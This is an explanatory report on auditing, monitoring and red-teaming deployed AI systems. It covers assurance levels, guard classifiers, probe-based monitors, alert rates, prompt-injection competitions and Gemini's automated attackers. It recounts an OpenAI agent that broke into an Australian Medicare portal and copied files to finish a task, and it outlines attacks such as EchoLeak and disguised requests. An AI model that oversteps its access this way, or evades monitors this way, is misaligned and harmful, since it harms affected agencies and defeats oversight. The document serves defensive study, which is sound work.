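Attestation identifies a file. To find out whether a company protects that file, tests it properly and acts on the results, somebody has to look inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can justify:

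| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can still miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
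| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Its cost estimates are rough guesses, and its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. Several of its many contributors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the market growing.

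The levels are useful mainly because an auditor who uses them has to state what the audit could not have found. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so a finding of no problems means little if the company is lying. AAL-4 is supposed to convince a reader who expects the company to cheat. Its methods include cutting open sample chips to look for tampering and paying rewards to whistleblowers.

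The paper also warns that an audit's findings can be accurate for the systems examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Auditors might study the best-behaved product while the company runs a riskier one internally, or inspect a well-defended API while the parameter files are stored on a poorly defended server. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company.

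They match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change:

- Once or twice a year, auditors assess governance, safety culture and general security in depth.
- After a training run, a release or an incident, they review whether the company followed its own rules.
- Automated monitoring continuously checks the API's behaviour, the system's configuration and patterns of use.

Certificates lapse automatically after a material change, but nobody has agreed on what counts as material. There is also little research on whether validation evidence stays valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by topic and found only 14 on this question.

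### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers gave outside assessors a more permanent role. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

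These arrangements go well beyond AAL-1, which can consist of a few weeks of queries. They fall short of AAL-3, at least at OpenAI, because an assessor limited to an agreed scope cannot examine anything suspicious outside it. AAL-3 also requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

Some redaction is necessary to avoid helping attackers. But the details may also embarrass the company that removes them, and a reader cannot tell whether a redaction hides attack instructions or bad results. An assessor can reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether the full evidence supports the published conclusion. Delaying a report matters more when the system is already in service, because customers keep using it in the meantime.

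## Monitoring a system in service

Even a company with resident auditors needs monitoring to notice an attack when it happens. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines monitoring as continuously observing a system in production by collecting and analysing data about it. Much of the work in the 136 studies it reviews concerns reliability. Correct answers are often unavailable in service, so many monitors look instead for drift, a gradual shift of real inputs away from the training data. Looking for drift is little use against a hostile email that reads like an ordinary business request.

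Security monitoring has three jobs:

- Blocking means deciding about a single request while the user waits.
- Campaign detection means recognising, hours or weeks later, that many requests belong to the same attack.
- Fault detection means noticing that a safeguard has stopped working, whether or not anyone is attacking.

An operator can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, a filter may block 99 hostile emails from one unknown sender without linking them, then let the hundredth through.

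### From a log to an incident report

Suppose a stranger sends a differently worded hostile email to each of twenty employees who use the email assistant. Whether the company notices depends on a chain of steps:

1. Logs preserve what happened. Anything missing from them is missing from every later investigation.
2. A guard classifier scores each exchange, and the software blocks those above a threshold.
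3. A check on actions compares each proposed tool call with what the employee asked for. Sending a message to an outside address is suspicious if she only wanted a summary, however innocent the email sounds.
4. Pattern analysis adds up weak signals across accounts, senders and days. Twenty slightly odd emails from one domain mean more than any one of them.
5. A person reviews the remaining alerts and decides whether there was an attack, whom it reached and what to switch off.
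6. An incident report informs the people affected, and the authorities where the law requires it.

The check on tool calls in the middle of this chain would not have caught EchoLeak. The email got past the input classifier, and the data left through an image in the assistant's answer rather than through a tool call. An investigator could still have found the image's web address in a log of the assistant's answers, if the company kept one.

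Complete logs are hard to keep because one task may run across many servers. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes complaints from practitioners about this problem.

### Training a guard classifier from written rules

A company that wants to block questions about chemical weapons has few real attacks to train a classifier on, and would rather not wait for more. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic generated the examples instead:

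1. People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted topics matter because without them the classifier blocks too much.
2. A model with no training in refusing writes requests on all these topics, and answers to them.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
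4. Two classifiers learn from the results, along with a large stock of harmless text. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high, so users can still read answers as they appear.

The company can extend the filter to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data. The same method makes it quicker to retrain the filter after a new attack.

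To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

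The overhead figures come from later, more lenient classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the attack success rate fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 10 million requests a day, they would cause 38,000 extra refusals daily. Anthropic acknowledges that one participant in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for this generation of classifiers.

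### A cheap first stage and a costlier second

Neither classifier saw the whole exchange, which left both open to attack. Attackers scattered a forbidden request through a harmless-looking file, or had the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such disguises also made the model's answers worse, though not consistently. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but 32 per cent under one disguise and 49 per cent under another. Attackers can therefore probably find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

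Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but cost 50 per cent more to run. The final system saves money by using this kind of classifier only when a much cheaper check flags something suspicious.

A linear probe can check for harmful content with very little extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. As the model writes, it computes long lists of these numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

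Two details of the training make the probe usable. The probe averages its score over 16 tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. The training also gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later.

If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

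Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. In this comparison, a weakness is serious if an attack exploiting it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
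| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The figures in the last row replace those from 2025 for added computing and refusals. Anthropic now puts the added computing at about 1 per cent, down from 23.7, and refusals at 0.05 per cent, down from 0.38. It measured the refusals over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036 per cent and a 5.4-fold reduction in computing for the intermediate system in the third row. No later figure directly replaces the attack success rate of 4.4 per cent, because the later tests mainly counted weaknesses per attempt.

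The saving in computing is very large. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it sounds, because the separate classifiers refused only 0.073 per cent in the newer comparison, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is even thinner. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were only as strong as the one in the third row, they would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none 48 per cent of the time. Even at the rate of the separate classifiers, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12 per cent. These figures treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The testers' questions and rewards also changed along the way.

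No tester had found a universal jailbreak for the final system when Anthropic published in January 2026. Bounty participants hadn't found one for the system in the third row either, but experts outside the bounty found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Most alerts are false when attacks are rare

A monitor with an excellent test score can still overwhelm a security team with false alerts. For example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

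If a share π of requests are attacks, and the monitor flags a share t of attacks and a share f of harmless requests, then the share of alerts that are true is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). Here π is one in 100,000. For half of the alerts to be true, f would have to be about equal to π, which is a hundredth of its current value.

It is usually easier to add a second stage that examines only the alerts. Suppose it keeps 98 per cent of the true ones and removes 99 per cent of the false ones:

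| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 93 | about 100 |

Now 48 per cent of the alerts are true. If each takes five minutes to review, the daily work falls from about 840 hours to 16, or from more than a hundred people to two.

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the second stage can remove 99 per cent of these false alerts. They are the harmless requests that most resemble attacks, and a classifier that clears ordinary requests easily may struggle with them. If it removes only 90 per cent, 1,000 false alerts remain and fewer than one alert in ten is true. The share of true alerts is also below one in ten if the second stage does remove 99 per cent but there are 10 attacks a day instead of 100. With 1,000 attacks a day, 90 per cent of the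 alerts would be true. A real operator doesn't know how many attacks there are, because nobody labels the ones it missed.

In Anthropic's system, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 per cent, so the second stage cleared about 99 per cent of the requests it received. This gives some idea of what is possible, but the probe flagged requests 55 times as often as the monitor in the example, and many of those requests were probably easy to clear.

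A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on 10 million requests a day would still mean 5,000 refusals, and nearly all the refused requests would be harmless if attacks are as rare as in the example. That may be tolerable for blocking, because each mistake annoys one user and takes up no analyst's time, but it would be far too many alerts for analysts to investigate. An operator can use the same classifier for both purposes by setting a stricter threshold for alerting people than for refusing to answer.

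### Attackers who try again

The example also assumes that attackers don't learn. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence against attackers that do. The defence adds protective instructions around the user's text, then has the same model check its answer for harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 9.7 per cent of harmful requests from a fixed list succeeded. When a second model rewrote each failed attack, with up to ten attempts, 45.0 per cent succeeded. Most of the rise remained even when the attacker was told only that an attack had failed and was not shown the reply.

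The defence also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 10 percentage points, and by nearly 18 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These defences take little compute, and the models run on one consumer graphics card, so the figures don't carry over to Anthropic's classifiers. Repeated attempts probably have an effect in the same direction there, though its size may differ.

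An earlier version of the defence had a first stage that decided which prompts needed protection. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed that stage. In a two-stage system, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second, so Anthropic sets its first stage to flag far more than it needs to.

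Repeated attacks from the same account are easier to detect, though. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that make 20 requests each, and five of those accounts send all 100 attacks. The operator uses only the first-stage monitor and raises an alert when the monitor flags an account three times in a day. An attacking account would almost certainly trigger the alert, since the monitor flags about 19 of its 20 requests. An innocent account would trigger it about once in a million days, so the whole service would produce roughly one false alert every two days. Counting flags by account would work far better here than adding a second stage.

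False flags on an innocent account aren't independent, because a toxicology student whose work triggers one will probably trigger more. An attacker can also open a hundred accounts and send one request from each. Counting flags per account therefore catches persistent amateurs, but professionals can avoid it if they spend money on more accounts. The results for Constitutional Classifiers don't measure how well such counting works, because those classifiers judge one exchange at a time.

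### Noticing that a safeguard has failed

False alarms have one benefit, which is that they make it easier to notice when a monitor breaks completely. If a monitor that normally raises about 10,000 alerts a day stops raising any, somebody should notice within hours.

The number of alerts doesn't show whether the monitor still catches attacks. Even with steady traffic, a daily total of about 10,000 alerts would vary by about 100, its square root, through chance alone. All 95 true alerts could therefore disappear without a visible change in the total.

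The operator can check that the monitor still works by sending known attacks through the live system. If it sends 20 a day and the monitor should catch 95 per cent, staff could investigate whenever the monitor catches fewer than 17. This threshold would cause a false alarm about once in two months. It would reveal a monitor that had stopped working on the first day, and if the catch rate fell to 70 per cent, it would trigger an investigation on nine days out of ten. The test can't show whether the monitor catches attacks that the operator has never seen.

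These checks have to cover the whole path to the user. During the bounty on Anthropic's prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Someone checking only the classifier's scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest account of why all this is difficult in practice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its researchers also read 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring, which for the email assistant might cover these questions:

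- Functionality: does it still summarise emails correctly?
- Operations: does it answer without outages or long delays?
- Human factors: do employees understand what it does, and how do they use it?
- Security: can attackers exploit or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what does its use do to people and society more widely?

The categories overlap. If a summary omits an important email, the functionality team may see a mistake where the security team would suspect an attacker.

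The report distinguishes gaps, which have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. One main gap is the lack of trusted guidelines. Participants often didn't know what to measure, or what to do after finding an anomaly. Another gap is that nobody sees the whole system, because a model's developer may not know how customers use it and the customers can't see inside it. Companies also have few established ways to share incidents, so they may learn nothing from attacks on each other.

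The barriers to monitoring include cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and vendors who release new versions faster than operators can adapt their monitors. Results vary from run to run, and a metric designed for one use may not suit another. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up as a service grows. Customers don't necessarily pay extra for monitoring, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents.

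The report lists only one additional barrier for security, the difficulty of detecting a model that behaves differently when it is being observed. The number is probably this low because most security complaints went into the general list.

The report records practitioners' views and doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works, so operators can't use it to choose a monitor. How often a complaint appears depends partly on who came to the workshops and which papers the researchers found. The report does support the claim that experienced people find monitoring hard and lack agreed methods.

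### Privacy

Rao and colleagues also list privacy as a barrier to every kind of monitoring. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A company that keeps these conversations to look for attackers also gives attackers something to steal, because anyone who breaks into the log can read the conversations without having to trick the model. Sharing the logs is even harder, because the law may require users' consent and contracts with business customers may forbid it.

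One way to protect users' privacy during monitoring is to study only aggregates. Anthropic's Clio tool reports patterns across many conversations, but its developers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail, and that Clio can't definitively establish what a user intended. The lost detail may include evidence that the same attacker runs two accounts.

Removing names from monitoring data only partly protects users' privacy. According to research cited in the NIST report, timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still identify its user, and software for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. Some monitoring tools instead keep all the data inside the company, which protects users from outsiders but not from the company or its staff.

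The conflict is most serious for campaign detection, because linking a person's requests over weeks is surveillance, whatever the motive. Blocking, by contrast, requires almost no storage. Anthropic's probe, for example, needs to carry only one number from each token to the next. Fault detection can use the operator's own test attacks, which contain no one's private information.

A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of unflagged conversations quickly, and keep flagged exchanges and a bare record of tool calls for longer. But the operator then can't search old unflagged conversations when somebody discovers a new attack. A company that deleted everything after 30 days couldn't have found the breach that OpenAI found in August 2026, which was already 54 days old.

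### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agent was an experimental model, meant only for internal use and running without all the safeguards of the public products. During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it struggled to find the figures, it got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands and copied internal files. No outsider had hijacked it, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

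The case therefore shows little about how well OpenAI monitors ChatGPT. It is useful because documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates of almost every step after the breach. This timeline combines those in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with the date of the public announcement:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
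| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

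The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that incident in July, the company began a search of its older records that covered billions of runs. Services Australia seems to have missed the intrusion too, since it first appears in the timeline as the recipient of OpenAI's email.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have detected the agents' activity and called in staff for urgent review. The claim is easy to believe now that the details of the attack are known, but replaying the June records for an outside assessor would be better evidence. OpenAI has also cut these research environments off from the live internet and gives the models stored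 copies of web pages instead. This change is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising an attack.

OpenAI took another 29 days to notify the agency, explaining that it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. That was a respectable reason, since a hasty warning can set people searching for the wrong thing, but the extra month didn't produce an accurate account. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, while its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The mistake matters because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has no reason to change them.

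OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could have sent an early notice saying what it knew, what it hadn't checked and when it would write again. The agency could then have fixed the security hole and examined its own records while OpenAI continued investigating. EU law already requires an early warning before the full report for some exploited flaws in products.

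The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours before a daily check. Participants in NIST's workshops had complained that they didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. That is a weak excuse here, because the flaw was an ordinary software flaw and the inbox existed for such reports. OpenAI also needed to telephone somebody, and the agency could check the inbox more than once a day.

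OpenAI also decided which incidents to disclose. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to several government websites, but the company had judged that one of the four cases, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its threshold for notification. OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and the data they downloaded appeared to be public. The institute's security team might still have wanted to know about the attempts.

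## Testing a system in service

Testing in service means attacking the running system, or a close copy of it, with its owner's permission, for as long as people use it. A monitor can only report attacks that somebody has made, but testing lets the operator find out whether the safeguards hold without waiting for a real attack.

Tests before release cannot keep a deployed AI system secure or show that it still is, because the system and its attackers keep changing. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe testing as a way to keep reducing risk rather than to prove that a system is correct.

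### Retesting after every change

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that software runs automatically after each change. The email assistant's suite would contain every attack that has worked and harmless requests that the assistant must still carry out. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the suite whenever the code, the instructions or the model version changes, and at other times too, because the provider may update the model without announcing it. They warn that a new instruction can improve the results in nine cases out of ten and make the tenth worse.

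A test suite is good at catching an old weakness that has come back, and nobody needs to be an expert to run it once it has been built. However, it cannot detect a weakness to an attack that nobody has added to it.

One run of each test is also too few. Mirto and colleagues point out that classical software testing assumes the same test gives the same result, and AI agents break that assumption. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had succeeded in a public competition, and many failed the second time against the same model. If an incomplete repair leaves an attack working one time in five, a single run would miss it 80 per cent of the time. The operator would need 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), so a suite of 500 attacks would take 7,000 runs after every change.

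### Red teams and automated attackers

People are still a good source of new attacks. A red team might spend two weeks attacking the assistant every six months. The team can notice combinations that no test suite contains, such as EchoLeak, which combined an input-filter bypass with an image URL and an approved domain. But if the company updates the assistant monthly, ten of the year's twelve versions will go into service without red-team testing. A small team also tends to reuse the attacks it knows.

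Google DeepMind ran into this problem with Gemini. Its staff found the first successful prompt injections by hand, but results varied from run to run and new models arrived too quickly for them to keep up. Google DeepMind (2025) called the manual search "slow and inefficient". Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the automated attackers that now run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. A typical test goes like this:

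1. Software writes a conversation that contains an invented secret, such as a passport number.
2. A simulated user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, in which the attacking program has hidden instructions.
3. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool in a way that would deliver the secret to the attacker.
4. The program revises its text in light of the result and tries again on other conversations.
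5. The best text then faces conversations that the program has never seen.

The last step matters because a real attacker doesn't know what the victim has been discussing, and can send one good text to thousands of people. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, the program always found a text that worked in more than 70 per cent of unseen conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

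These tests attacked the model without the public product's further safeguards, so the figures overstate the danger to users and can't reveal faults in those safeguards. An automated attacker also looks only for the outcomes it has been set up to score. In the tests above, an attack that made the model leave the one important email out of a summary would have counted as a failure.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

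A static test replays attacks that somebody prepared earlier, without regard to the system's current defences. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defended system responds and changes the attack accordingly. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked, then tested it both ways:

| Test | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
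| Strongest adaptive attack, email task | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, calendar task | 100% | 94.6% |

The three rows involve different tools and secrets, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness with the static test alone. The training did help, most clearly against the weaker attack methods, one of which had its success rate fall from 98.6 per cent to zero on the calendar task. But an attacker can choose the method that works. It may also matter that the training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

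Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make the attack stronger. When Google tried three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version did at least as well as the old one in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences deprive the search of useful feedback without removing the weakness. Testers should therefore run the old attacks as well.

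Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. So once an operator has repaired every weakness exposed by a fixed suite of attacks, a perfect score on that suite shows that the repairs are still in place. It doesn't measure how well the system would resist new attacks. The operator should report results on the fixed suite separately from results against new attacks.

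Google's later practice combines the two kinds of test. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company keeps one catalogue of attacks from its red teams, its automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce the attacks, remove duplicates and assign each remaining one to someone. Software then generates variants, some for training defences and some for testing them. Google tests a change to a defence by attacking applications such as Gmail and Docs with the change in place and without it.

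Testing the system in service is better than testing the bare model because it covers the product people use. But the attack variants used for testing are derived from the same catalogue as those used for training, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to an unrelated attack. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but doesn't give a rate.

### Paying outsiders to attack

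A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it. OpenAI's top reward is nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Bounties are useful because outsiders bring ideas that the company's staff didn't have, and they usually attack the real product.

An unclaimed bounty may mean that the system is strong or that nobody tried very hard, and the company can't easily tell which because it seldom hears about failed attempts. Researchers also have little reason to look for weaknesses that the bounty's rules exclude, and a criminal who can earn more by using a flaw won't report it.

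Competitions deal with the first problem by recording every attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform belonging to Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in simulated settings, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition on the same platform, which covered only indirect prompt injection:

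| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions about 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. This is probably a coincidence, because the second used newer models and stricter rules. A winning attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's answer.

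In the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded against every model in every kind of scenario. The organisers then picked 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

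The 2025 competition also showed that attacks often transfer, meaning they work on models they weren't made for. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. If a company uses one model to do the work and another from the same developer to check it, an attack in a single email may therefore succeed against both.

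Dziemian and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on each of the other models, where between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded. None of the collected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, succeeded against Opus 4.5.

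Competitions distort results in their own ways. Participants in the later one could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action to cause. Few real attackers would have these advantages, but the participants had only one turn in which to cause the action. The results also depended heavily on a few people. The most versatile template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all its versions came from one participant, without whom several models would have looked more secure.

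People who can test AI agents by attacking them may be getting scarcer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a competition that began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack agents because it takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If attacks succeed less often in future competitions, it could be because the models have improved or because the best attackers stayed away.

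### Is the tester as good as the attacker?

All these methods share a difficulty, which is clearest as an argument:

1. A security claim covers attackers up to some level of ability.
2. A failed attack shows that this tester, with this much time and these tools, found no way in.
3. A more able attacker might find a way that the tester missed.
4. So a passed test supports the claim only if the tester is at least as able as the attackers it covers.

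For example, a tester with only the attacks that beat Qwen3 would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though someone else in the same competition broke it. The argument applies only to passed tests, because a successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim even if the tester was a beginner.

Developers can reply that their testers have large advantages over any outsider. They may have the model's parameters, the system prompt and the filters, and they can make millions of attempts without losing their accounts. Google's testers assumed that request limits and monitoring would not hinder them. If testers fail under these conditions, an attacker who has to guess should do worse.

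This is a good reply for known methods, because taking away information rarely makes the same attack easier. It is much weaker for methods the testers haven't thought of. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, the strongest method on both tasks used only the model's replies. Two other methods also used the probabilities the model assigned to possible replies, but their success rates on the calendar task were 59.6 per cent and zero, compared with 94.6 per cent for the strongest method. So the extra access didn't make up for a less effective search.

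Computing power is a smaller advantage when a successful attack costs $10. Testers also have limited time because they have to deliver a report, while attackers can keep going for as long as the system runs. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off by the end.

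I think the argument is right about the risk, but "only if" is too strong. When a mediocre tester fails to break a system, that is still evidence about mediocre attackers, and a company has reason to care about those too. It is sensible to describe the tester in the claim. "Three specialists who had the system prompt and two weeks failed to extract mailbox content" is less impressive than "the assistant resists attack", but a reader can judge what it is worth.

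An operator can also check how good its testers are. It could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the assistant and count how many the testers find. If they find only four and then report no weaknesses in the real system, that report deserves little confidence. Following a suggestion in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the operator could also try the testers' attacks on other models, since strong attacks tend to transfer.

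### Checking that alarms and tests can go off

A drill tests whether somebody acts on an alert, as well as whether the monitor still flags known attacks. The operator might plant a harmless attack without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to suspend the assistant's account. Drills reveal simple but serious faults, such as an alert that goes to a former employee. A practice message to the Australian agency's inbox for security tips would have revealed that staff checked it only once a day. Drills can miss such faults if the staff know the date and prepare.

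Tests can also fail silently. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited software for testing agents against prompt injection and found that 39 of the software's 43 attacks never reached the agent. The software could place an attack only if the description of where to put it matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it placed nothing, reported no error and still counted the run as an attack.

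The scoring was also wrong, because the software recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even for the user's own task. This rule gave a success rate of 21.7 per cent on 258 recorded runs. When Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool, the rate was 1.2 per cent. Careless scoring can therefore overstate a system's vulnerability, while undelivered attacks can hide it.

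Shaw's replacement will not start unless every attack is placed in material that the agent will read and has a success condition that can be met. As a further precaution, the tester can run the suite against a version of the system with its defences switched off. If no attack succeeds there either, the tester should suspect a fault in the suite before crediting the model with resisting the attacks.

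### Testing without doing harm

A realistic test can do damage. If a tester plants the resignation-letter attack in a real employee's mailbox and it works, the chief executive receives the letter. Testers can avoid this by using invented employees, invented secrets and a separate copy of the system, but a copy always differs from the original in some way. Tests on a copy of the email assistant that couldn't load pictures from approved domains would have missed the last step of EchoLeak. One compromise is to run dangerous attacks on the copy and harmless versions on the live service, with the harmless versions trying to extract a random marker instead of a secret.

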